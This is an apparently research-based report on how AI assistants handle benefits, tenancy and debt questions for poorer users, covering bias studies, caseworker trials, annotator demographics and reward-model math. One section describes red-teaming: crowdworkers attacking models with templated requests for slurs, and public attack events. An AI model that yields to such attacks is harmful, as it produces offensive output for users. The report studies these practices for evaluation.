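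Research on teaching shows how hard it is to tell help from neglect by reading level alone. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o, to explain mathematics and science to students with invented profiles, 100 from India and 100 from the United States. Every model gave poorer students simpler explanations, in both countries. The gap between the most and least privileged combinations of traits reached 2.55 school grades. Even among students at the IITs, India's elite engineering colleges, those with low incomes or from oppressed castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their privileged peers.

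Gupta and colleagues treat this as harm, but the formulas behind those grades depend largely on word and sentence length, so they would give a lower grade to a clear explanation as well as to a thin one. Another of their tasks provides stronger evidence. The models had to choose among five problems with solutions, from easy to hard, for each student, and broadly the same groups got the easier problems. A student who gets easier problems because of a low income misses material, and income is a poor guide to whether someone admitted to an elite college can follow a proof. The prompts gave the models little except the student's profile, which invites stereotyping, but a tutoring company that passes students' backgrounds to a model would create the same conditions.

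The health questions from *MIRA* are a better test because Xu and colleagues checked each reply against a list of what it should contain. All five models left out somewhat more when the wording suggested little medical knowledge. Completeness fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, and practical steps were weaker by 0.08 points. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 replies. Casual language alone did not make replies less complete, so the loss came with the missing medical terms and looser structure.

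This is the clearest sign that fairly recent assistants give less to people who sound less informed, but the effect is small. The gap in completeness between GPT-5.4 and the older Llama 3.3 70B was more than six times as large, so the choice of assistant mattered much more than the wording. Part of the loss may be reasonable, though leaving out what to do next is harder to defend. For example, one of the original questions is about how osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone, are activated. Someone who asks in everyday words why bones weaken after menopause may not want the cell biology, but an answer without it would score lower on the checklist.

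The length of a reply is no better a guide than its reading level. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026), financial advice for women and men differed in length by only about one word on average, but the monthly income after following it was about 25% higher for men. Part of that gap reflects different assumptions about what men and women started with.

No published experiment seems to have applied this kind of check to benefits, tenancy or debt while varying only how poor or educated the user appears. Benefits are especially difficult to test because entitlement depends partly on income, so changing the user's income may change the right answer. Researchers have to signal the user's background through something the rules ignore, such as a former job, schooling or writing style.

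Vals AI's SNAP scenarios would suit such a test, since the simulated client already has a background sheet. Researchers could add one line to make the client a former accountant or a former cleaner, and count the missed options and warnings separately from the other rubric points. They would need many conversations, because an effect as small as the one in the health test, two or three percentage points, would be about as large as the chance variation between two single runs of 230 scenarios. Running every scenario five times with each version of the client would take 2,300 conversations. At October's prices, that would cost about $180 with MiMo V2.6 Pro or $9,100 with Claude Opus 5, not counting grading.

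## What people do with the answers

Most tests of AI assistants don't measure what people do with the answers. A claimant still has to decide whether to believe an answer and then act on it, sometimes with help from a caseworker who also has to decide whether to believe it. In studies that give people an assistant's answers, the assistant's own score is often a poor predictor of how well the people do.

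### Caseworkers and SNAP questions

For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers through non-profit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average. They help clients with many public programmes, so few can specialise in SNAP. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions on California's version of SNAP, and the researchers asked them not to use Google or any other help.

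The researchers deliberately made the questions hard by basing them on mistakes that auditors find in real SNAP cases, and at least two SNAP experts verified each answer. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from the income that counts towards SNAP. Only older or disabled clients can do this.

A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a simulated chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers had collected right and wrong answers beforehand from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With SNAP experts, they had picked the most helpful right answer to each question and the most plausible wrong answer, if there was one. They showed each caseworker between none and 21 wrong suggestions, so the simulated chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

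| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

Even the worst chatbots helped on average, because caseworkers on their own got about half of these questions wrong. But caseworkers' scores started to lag behind the chatbot's when it was around 80% accurate, and then levelled off. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers scored 65% when every suggestion they saw was right, compared with 22% for the control group, but they could have scored 100% by copying the suggestions. Only 17 people saw a chatbot in the middle range of accuracy, so the point at which scores level off is uncertain.

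The researchers measured the harm from wrong suggestions on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw one.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Caseworkers answered 75% of easy questions correctly without the chatbot, but a wrong suggestion from it cut that share to about 30%.

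Whether a fallible chatbot helps therefore depends on what caseworkers already know. If a right suggestion adds *G* points to their score and a wrong one takes away *L*, the chatbot helps when its accuracy is above *L* / (*G* + *L*). On easy questions *G* is 10.4 and *L* is 45.3, so the chatbot has to be right more than 81% of the time. On hard questions 17% is enough. (This assumes that a wrong suggestion does as much harm coming from a good chatbot as from a bad one, which fits the researchers' finding that overall accuracy made almost no difference once they took account of whether each suggestion was right.)

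The 81% is a rough figure. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, and the researchers assigned the final difficulty labels after seeing how the control group did. A question could count as easy partly because a few people in that group guessed well, which would exaggerate the damage. The suggestions were also unusually persuasive because the experts had chosen the most plausible mistakes. Caseworkers can also look things up at work, where about 63% of those in the study use Google at least once a day.

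The results are a concern for any organisation that relies on trained staff to catch an assistant's mistakes. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported using about 70% of the suggestions and agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. Caseworkers who had agreed with earlier suggestions were likely to agree with the next one, so their decisions seem to have depended more on habit than on the answer.

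Nava, a company that builds technology for public services, has a real chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, and a third of the study's participants had taken part in its pilot. It answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. Caseworkers who used their own judgement with a chatbot of similar quality averaged 73%, so they would have scored higher by copying its every answer. This doesn't justify copying, because trivial slips and wrong answers on eligibility count equally in the score, and a caseworker who copies everything will never catch the serious mistakes. Nava's chatbot also scored only 76% when it had to answer in its own words, as it would for real clients, instead of choosing from a list.

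Careless reading doesn't seem to explain the results, although 37% of participants failed an attention check that told them to pick an obviously wrong answer. Those who passed scored 50.4% without a chatbot and 76.6% with the best chatbots, almost the same as the whole group. The researchers kept everyone in the main analysis, reasoning that distracted participants are, if anything, closer to real working conditions. The median question took about as long with a suggestion (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds).

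The experiment also included a small test of whether caseworkers treat clients differently. Changing a client's age or gender when the rules made it irrelevant had no significant effect on caseworkers' accuracy. But on four questions whose answer depended on the client's circumstances, like the one about medical travel, unaided caseworkers scored 33%, compared with 51% on the others. When they saw a wrong suggestion, their score on those four questions fell to 7%.

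### People who ask for themselves

Claimants and tenants who use an assistant alone have to work out what to tell it as well as judge what it suggests. The largest trial of this kind is about health. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

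When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, people often left it out of their final answer. A model typically offered two or more possible conditions, about a third of them correct, and users were only slightly better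 than chance at picking the right ones.

Both kinds of loss could happen with an eviction notice. A tenant may not mention how the notice arrived, and may then overlook the one sentence in the answer about staying until the tribunal makes an order. The models also cause some of the failures. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms to GPT-4o or a rival model, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to seek emergency care.

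The trial also casts doubt on tests that use a language model in place of the user. Bean and colleagues repeated it with simulated patients, who found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their scores on each scenario were at best weakly related to those of the real participants. The Public Benefits Bench relies on a simulated client too, so its conversation scores may well be higher than they would be with real clients. The gap could differ for SNAP, since Bean and colleagues used older models and medical scenarios.

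The study's participants weren't ill, and earned £2.25 each for the task. A tenant facing eviction has more reason to read carefully, but is also under more stress. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing facts. The researchers say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap between the information a model has and what people get from it.

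*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya, from food sellers to car washers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that a random half of the owners could ask a GPT-4 business adviser for help over WhatsApp from May to November 2023, and that four in five had never used generative AI.

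The researchers detected no average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%, according to the abstract of the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The two groups differed in which advice they chose to follow, but apparently not in what they asked or what advice they got.

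The difference was in how people used the answers, so a test that graded only the answers wouldn't have shown it. Two food sellers might get the same list of ideas, and one might choose a discount that the business can't afford. Someone with debts also has to choose between disputing a claim, negotiating and paying. A SNAP client who has missed an interview has fewer options, so the Kenyan result may apply less to benefits. The weaker firms also weren't necessarily run by the poorest or least educated owners.

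Assistants can help people in poorer countries in the right setting. *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact* (Arundel, 2025) cites a World Bank trial of an after-school programme in Nigeria, in which pupils who used an AI tutor got significantly better test scores. The result might be better because an organised programme with a set subject leaves less to the user's judgement than running a business does.

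### Legal aid and advice charities

Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes Caddy, an assistant that Citizens Advice has tested in Britain. Advisers use it on behalf of clients, who have no direct contact with it. When an adviser enters a client's question, Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance and drafts a reply. A supervisor approves, edits or rejects the draft before the adviser explains the answer to the client.

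The pilot ran for four to six weeks in six local offices. Supervisors approved 80% of the drafts, and the time to get a reply fell from ten minutes to four. *Caddy*, a summary from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), describes a randomised trial in which advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's issue.

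The last of these figures comes closest to measuring what happened to clients, but it is hard to interpret. If advisers without Caddy resolved 40% of issues, those with it would have resolved 60%, but the summary gives neither percentage. It also doesn't define "resolve", and an adviser might consider a deposit dispute resolved once the tenant knows how to claim, even if the landlord still has the money.

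An 80% approval rate doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were accurate, because supervisors may miss mistakes. They know more than the trainees they support, but the Los Angeles caseworkers also had experience and still accepted many plausible mistakes. Citizens Advice was exploring whether experienced advisers could approve low-risk answers themselves instead of waiting for a supervisor. That would save time, but years of experience were only weakly related to how well the Los Angeles caseworkers did. Having Caddy ask follow-up questions is a more promising change, because vague queries had produced some of its worst answers.

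The Money Advice Trust, the charity behind National Debtline, has tried using AI to draft the letters its advisers send clients after a call, which confirm the advice and list what to do next. The Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports on two pilots that produced more than 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed only two or three minutes of editing. A clear letter might well help someone who has forgotten much of a stressful phone call, but these figures measure how much editing the drafts needed, not what clients did after reading them.

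Chien and Kim (2025) ran a larger study of legal aid staff in the United States, *Generative AI and Legal Aid*. They gave 91 people paid AI tools for one to two months and gave a random subset extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues. They report that 90% of participants felt more productive, but according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*, only a quarter reported a medium to high increase. Because everyone in the pilot had the tools, random assignment can show the effect of the extra support but not of the AI.

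People's impressions of their own productivity can also be wrong. In a trial that Arundel describes, experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them 20% more productive, but they took 19% longer to finish their tasks. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then. The trial is still a reason to time legal aid staff as well as ask them how much time they save, particularly since that time helps clients only if the organisation uses it to see more people or do better work.

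### Benefits received and homes kept

None of these completed studies measured whether a client received benefits or kept a home. The Kenyan trial came closest to that kind of final outcome by measuring profit, which is what a trader wants from business advice. Gosciak and colleagues considered measuring SNAP take-up, but thought it was too far removed from a caseworker's answer and that too many other things affected it.

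An improvement in answers can lead to a much smaller increase in the number of people who get benefits. As a rough example, suppose 100 eligible people ask a caseworker whether to apply for SNAP, and the best chatbot raises the number who get the right answer from 49 to 76. If half of the extra 27 then apply, and a third of those applications fail for procedural reasons, about nine more people get benefits. That gain would be well worth having, but a study would need many more than 100 clients to detect it reliably.

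Take-up is also an awkward measure of good advice, because sometimes the right answer is that the client doesn't qualify. A caseworker who stops giving ineligible clients false hope might reduce the number of applications. Counting how many eligible clients receive the correct payment would be fairer, but researchers would need access to the agency's records.

Some participants in the GOV.UK Chat pilots said the assistant had helped them decide what to do next or saved them a phone call, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government*. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines Reddit posts by people who had used AI for legal problems. Among posts that described a clear consequence, favourable accounts outnumbered unfavourable ones by about 20 to one, but people who win are probably keener to post.

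In the same posts, users reported success in 50.0% of disputes in which neither side had a lawyer, but in only 25.8% of those in which the other side had one. A landlord's lawyer would make a case harder to win with or without AI, so the gap doesn't show that the assistant's advice was worse in those cases.

Court records don't depend on people reporting their own success. *The New Pro Se* (2026) uses them to study people who bring civil cases in US federal courts without a lawyer, including how their cases end. It points out that such cases could rise because more people can draft a claim, even if no more of them get a remedy. Federal plaintiffs are also in a very different position from most tenants, whose eviction cases are normally in state or local courts.

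A trial of the chatbot Housing Helper in the London borough of Southwark should provide more direct evidence. The Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice* describes how it gives advice in more than 100 languages and drafts letters to landlords or the council. It uses only sources such as government guidance, Citizens Advice and the housing charity Shelter. The council identifies residents who might benefit, and a random half of them are offered Housing Helper while the rest receive the usual services. The trial covers about 9,000 households, according to Arundel and Whelan's *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention*. Results are due in spring 2027.

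The researchers will measure whether the chatbot reduces the number of "homelessness duties owed", meaning cases in which the council has a legal duty to help because a household is homeless or soon could be. This is a real outcome in official records, but it could be misleading. If the chatbot tells a family about its right to help, the family may go to the council instead of moving in with relatives, which would raise the number even though the family was better off.

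Low use could also hide a benefit. Suppose 4% of households would normally be owed a duty, and Housing Helper halves that risk for those who use it. With 4,500 households in each group, the council would owe a duty to about 180 in the group not offered the chatbot. If 60% of the group offered it used it, their number would fall to about 126, a difference too large for chance to explain. If only 10% used it, the number would be about 171, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of nine. Low use is a real possibility, as the GOV.UK app's chatbot showed. The trial will need to report how many households used Housing Helper. Otherwise, a disappointing result could mean either that the advice didn't work or that hardly anyone asked for it.

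## Who rates and attacks the models during training

Suppose an annotator has to choose between two answers to someone in Washington State who has just received papers for a debt lawsuit. One answer correctly gives the deadline for replying as 20 days. The other gives it as 30 days, but is friendlier and explains the form more clearly. An annotator who doesn't know the correct deadline may choose the second answer, and training on this choice will make the assistant a little more likely to give the wrong deadline.

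In this way, assistants could end up worse at problems that the people training them have never had. This might explain some of their mistakes about benefits, tenancy and debt, alongside other causes such as unpublished rules. How much it explains depends partly on who the annotators are, and OpenAI's fullest account of its annotators is from 2022.

### The contractors behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

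Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. Seventeen had a university degree and 14 were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%, or about three people. (53% gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, which *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies develop language models, misreports as the share based in Southeast Asia.) The survey results don't cover income, or whether anyone had claimed a benefit or faced eviction.

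OpenAI selected the contractors partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own choices. This screening removes careless workers but can also remove people who have good reasons to disagree. A candidate who had been through an eviction might look like a poor annotator for ranking a blunt answer that gives the deadline above a polite one that doesn't.

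The contractors' instructions probably mattered as much as who the contractors were. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when rating answers for training, but reversed the order for the final tests. Under the test guidelines, a much more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less truthful, except on high-stakes subjects such as legal advice and loan applications. So OpenAI had considered the risk of bad legal advice, but applied the stricter rule only when grading the model, not when training it. A contractor following the training instructions could have chosen the friendlier answer about the debt lawsuit despite doubts about the date.

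The contractors also had few chances to rate answers about benefits, tenancy or debt, so even a team of former SNAP claimants would have had little to correct. Most of the prompts they ranked answers to came from OpenAI's customers, who at first joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Only 3.9% of the test prompts were requests for advice. The illustrative prompts in the paper's appendix include requests for rap lyrics, science fiction recommendations and a summary for a second-grader, but none concerns a benefit, a landlord or a debt.

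OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) argues that, where people might disagree about what a model should do, the annotators should include members of the groups it will affect. But the company's next projects needed annotators who could handle difficult tasks. *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, used 56 contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. Five of them supplied about half of the data, so even a varied team's data may mostly reflect the views of a few people.

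### What companies disclose now

*Decoding Alignment* found no further information about OpenAI's annotators for GPT-4 or later work. Other large companies aren't much more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Thirty-four of these concern what goes into a model, including human work, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points.

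Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has scored developers' transparency in detail. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the model o3, lists the sources of new human-made data, the instructions to workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections as "Not disclosed". According to CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic gets such data for Claude 4 from its own teams and various outside vendors. The company publishes wellbeing standards for crowd workers, but doesn't name the vendors or give rates of pay, and says further details are proprietary.

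Anthropic's newer documents add little. The 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 lists the crowd workers' tasks in the same words as the Claude 4 card from a year earlier. The section on crowd workers in the Claude Opus 5 card is less than a page long.

IBM earned all 34 points, so companies can disclose more if they want to. But even full marks wouldn't show annotators' education or whether they know anything about the subjects they rate, which is what matters here. The index covers where annotators live, what they earn and what instructions they get.

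The size of the workforce is often unknown. The Nation (2025) reported that the number of Google's contractors isn't public, but that as many as 12,000 people may work on its AI through seven to ten firms. In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied 52 people who commission data work on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and found that they often had naive ideas about who the workers were and what they could do.

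The work has also changed since InstructGPT. Wan and colleagues name Turing and Mercor among the newer suppliers of human-made data. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave prices for a single training task that suggest many hours of skilled work rather than a quick choice between two answers. A housing lawyer could write such a task, but the companies don't publish how many of their specialists know housing law.

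Models now do some of the rating. In their 2024 reports to the index, several companies said they used no human labour to create training data. A judge model chose some of the preferred answers for Olmo 3. If a developer gives a judge model written principles to apply, the backgrounds of the people who wrote them may matter more than any annotator's. A judge model's training may also cover more state law than a contractor in Manila knows. But a judge model isn't a dependable substitute for an expert. The one that Vals AI picked for its SNAP test was given the rubric, and its ratings still differed from the experts' on about a fifth of the rubric points.

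### Low pay and knowledge of the benefits system

Some annotators are poor. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers' median wage was $15 an hour. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. About 22% had been homeless because they couldn't afford housing.

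These shares may be too high for American data workers as a whole, because the organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks and were campaigning for better conditions. The respondents' jobs also varied, from checking search results to training chatbots. Even so, some of the people who help build AI in the United States have evidently claimed SNAP themselves.

An annotator's education is a poor guide to whether they have experience of benefits, tenancy or debt problems. Futurism describes a woman with an Ivy League doctorate, interviewed for Karen Hao's documentary on data workers, who moved in with her sister and relied on food stamps. A survey like OpenAI's would count her as highly educated, but she has dealt with a benefits office. An annotator in Dhaka who earns a fraction of what her former classmates do may know what it is like to fall behind on rent, but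 have no reason to know how a housing court in Ohio works.

American experience can mislead too, because the rules vary from place to place. Someone whose savings ruled them out of SNAP in Texas might mark down an answer that correctly tells a Californian with $10,000 in the bank to apply. Personal experience is probably more useful for noticing what an answer leaves out. Someone who has spent an hour on hold knows that "contact your local office" is little help, and may check whether the answer includes what to do if nobody picks up.

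An annotator who can only choose between two answers can't record that kind of knowledge, and has to pick one even if both leave out the same step. Several workers interviewed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity were frustrated that they couldn't give detailed feedback that might improve the tools they rated. More than half of respondents with a target time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been trained enough to do. With too little time or training, a former claimant may be no more likely than anyone else to check a date.

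Companies could at least find out what their annotators know. Ouyang and colleagues explain that OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates about which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. Companies could easily add a similar question about SNAP or eviction cases.

### What red-teamers look for

Red-teamers might catch harmful advice that annotators had rewarded, if they knew to look for it. The most detailed public account of their work, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), describes how Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers in the United States attack its models 38,961 times. About 50 of them carried out 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and could finish at least two sets an hour. About two-thirds of the 115 who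 answered a survey had a degree, twice the national share, and 92% reported no disability.

Anthropic told the attackers to make the assistant misbehave and say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It gave a few example topics but let people choose their own, so it didn't assign anyone to check whether the assistant would miss a benefits deadline or wrongly concede an eviction. When reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying.

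The attackers overlooked more than poor people's problems. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that involved writing code, even though Anthropic had trained the models partly on Python code. Workers were told to make the chatbot offensive, so that is mostly what they tried to do, and the pay encouraged quick methods. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another.

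A wrong deadline is also harder to recognise than an insult. After each message, the red-teamer saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues admit that they didn't know whether the workers had the expertise to judge some of the answers, such as instructions for making a bomb. Those instructions at least look dangerous, whereas two polite replies to a tenant, one with the wrong number of days, both look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Even on the attacks that people did attempt, reviewers often disagreed about which had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

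Companies now also use outside testers. Anthropic reports that internal and external red-teamers tried to break the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Its summary of other safety results covers suicide and self-harm, child safety, bias, and the refusal of harmless requests. It is reasonable to test these serious matters first, but none of these categories covers a wrong date for a benefits hearing. If Anthropic has asked anyone to look for such mistakes, it hasn't reported this prominently.

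Members of the public also attack models at organized events. In 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked several companies' models. Such events are a good way to find security faults, but their visitors are probably not the best judges of an answer about Section 8 housing vouchers. The same exercise in the waiting room of a legal aid office might reveal quite different problems.

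### How a reward model pools its annotators

Anthropic used the red-teamers' choices between replies to train a model that scores how harmful a reply is, much as OpenAI used its contractors' rankings to train a reward model. Such a model gives each answer a single number, *r*, and predicts choices from the difference between two numbers. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

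If the two answers have the same number, the predicted chance of choosing A is 50%. The more A's number exceeds the other answer's, the closer the chance gets to 100%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the annotators' choices as closely as possible, and the formula doesn't include who made each choice.

Imagine that 90% of annotators choose A over B 80% of the time, and that the other 10% choose A only 20% of the time. If everyone rates equally often, the share of choices that go to A is

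0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The best-fitting difference between the two numbers is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The majority's choices alone would have given 1.39, and the minority's −1.39. Because the difference is positive, the assistant learns to prefer A. The minority's choices make the difference a little smaller, but the reward model doesn't show that one group preferred B. It would be exactly the same if every annotator had chosen A 74% of the time.

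Checking how often annotators agree doesn't reveal whether a minority holds a consistent view. If 74% of choices favour one answer, two annotators picked at random will agree about 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²), whether the other 26% are slips or come from a group that consistently prefers the other answer. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of examples, and that figure doesn't show which kind of disagreement made up the rest. In most cases only one contractor rated each comparison, so disagreement couldn't appear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average preference may be the wrong target, and suggest that a minority's choices might deserve more weight when a text mainly affects that minority.

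The percentages in this calculation are shares of the choices, not of the people. If the dissenting 10% of annotators made half of all the choices, A and B would tie. Five people provided half the data for *WebGPT*, so a few prolific annotators could easily shift the result in either direction.

Outvoting a minority of annotators may do little damage when the disagreement is about tone, but when it is about a fact, the minority may be the only people who know the answer. In the debt lawsuit example, A is the friendly answer with the wrong deadline and B is the answer with the right one. If 10% of annotators know Washington's rule and always choose B, while the rest have no preference and split evenly, A gets 45% of the choices and the reward model learns to prefer B. If 60% of the rest instead choose A for its friendlier wording, A gets 54% and the reward model learns to prefer the answer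 with the wrong deadline. The informed annotators would then have to make more than a sixth of the choices to prevent this.

So a few knowledgeable annotators can correct a mistake when raters have no other reason to favour the answer, but they will often fail to correct one that reads well. Tenants and claimants are least likely to catch that kind of mistake.

### Does it matter who the annotators are?

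*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check whether disagreements follow people's backgrounds. It covers 1,500 English speakers from many countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model, then talked to models and rated the replies. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, they had no guidelines on what a good answer looks like.

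PRISM lets researchers see dissenting groups whose preferences a reward model would average away. But it focuses by design on controversial and value-laden subjects. Poorer and richer participants could prefer different answers about whether benefits should be more generous without either group being mistaken, whereas if they disagreed about the deadline for answering a lawsuit, at least one group would be wrong. Evidence that groups differ on questions of value is a good reason to recruit varied annotators for those questions, but it is weak evidence about questions of fact.

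On factual questions, raters' time and access to the rules may matter more than their background. *WebGPT*'s contractors spent about ten minutes on each comparison, long enough to look up a deadline on a court's website. A well-educated contractor in Manila with ten minutes and a link to WashingtonLawHelp would probably choose the right answer more reliably than an American debtor working quickly from memory.

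The experiment with caseworkers in Los Angeles supports this. They helped clients with benefits for a living, yet plausible but wrong suggestions from the simulated chatbot often misled them. Choosing the better of two answers is a different task, but if caseworkers like these replaced ordinary annotators and also worked without looking anything up, they might still reward many convincing mistakes.

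None of these studies tested whether annotators' backgrounds affect how accurately an assistant answers questions about benefits, housing or debt. It is therefore reasonable to suspect, but not established, that assistants do worse on these subjects because the wrong people rate them. For this to be true, different people would have to rate such answers differently, the training data would have to contain enough of these answers to matter, and later stages of training would have to preserve the effect. InstructGPT's small share of advice requests suggests that the training data may often have contained too few.

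A small study could check the first condition. Researchers could take 200 pairs of answers about SNAP, each with one answer that experts had confirmed was right and one that they had confirmed contained a serious mistake. Ordinary annotators, former claimants and caseworkers would each choose the better answer, and a random half of each group would be allowed to look up the rules. A separate set of pairs, in which both answers are accurate but one leaves out a practical step, would show whether former claimants are better at noticing omissions.

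If the groups differed, researchers could train a copy of the same open model on each group's choices and test the copies on the Public Benefits Bench. If the groups didn't differ but everyone who could look up the rules did much better, companies would gain more from giving their existing annotators extra time than from recruiting new ones.

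## Changes to training and products

Besides recruiting different annotators, developers can improve an assistant's help with benefits, tenancy or debt by training it to ask for missing facts, scoring its practice answers against experts' lists, removing details about the user that shouldn't matter, or connecting it to the official rules. Some of these changes require retraining the model, but others need only software around an existing model, so a charity or a state agency could make them itself.

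### Asking before answering

In the current version of Vals AI's benchmark, conversation with a simulated client raised scores on SNAP questions far more than web search did, but that client had the facts ready, and real people leave facts out. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, read real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each and then describe them from memory, as the plaintiff might to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the details central to the dispute and the others 68.1%, in descriptions of similar length. The sample is tiny, but everyone in it was at university, and someone who left school at sixteen might well omit more.

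When researchers gave three advanced models incomplete case descriptions, only 4% to 7% of the replies mentioned that essential facts were missing. More than a third simply predicted the verdict.

The easiest remedy is to instruct the assistant to ask for more information when the facts don't settle the case. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ten models on 432 cases, each in a complete and an incomplete version. Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling the two versions apart, but it scored only 0.72, where guessing would score about 0.5. When the researchers made it ask, it found a useful question within two tries in 74% of the incomplete cases. The questions generally improved the models' predictions, but they were still 24% worse on average than with complete descriptions.

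Training can go further than instructions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with only an instruction either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method therefore has separate rewards for how a model asks and when it asks. To teach how, it measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a second, fixed model assigns to the right answer. Suppose that probability is 0.2 when a tenant asks whether a notice is valid, and 0.6 once the tenant adds that it came by text message. The question that drew out this fact earns ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. A question whose answer leaves the probability unchanged earns zero. To teach when, the method adds a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the request was ambiguous.

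In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hide some details of a complete request and let the model question a simulated user who knows them all but reveals them only when asked. The model is rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovers, which can be weighted by importance. If the details hidden from a tenant's case were the date of the notice (weight 1.0), the length of the fixed term (0.8), how the notice arrived (0.7) and the rent (0.1), asking about the first two would earn a reward of 1.8/2.6, or 69%, compared with 31% for the last two.

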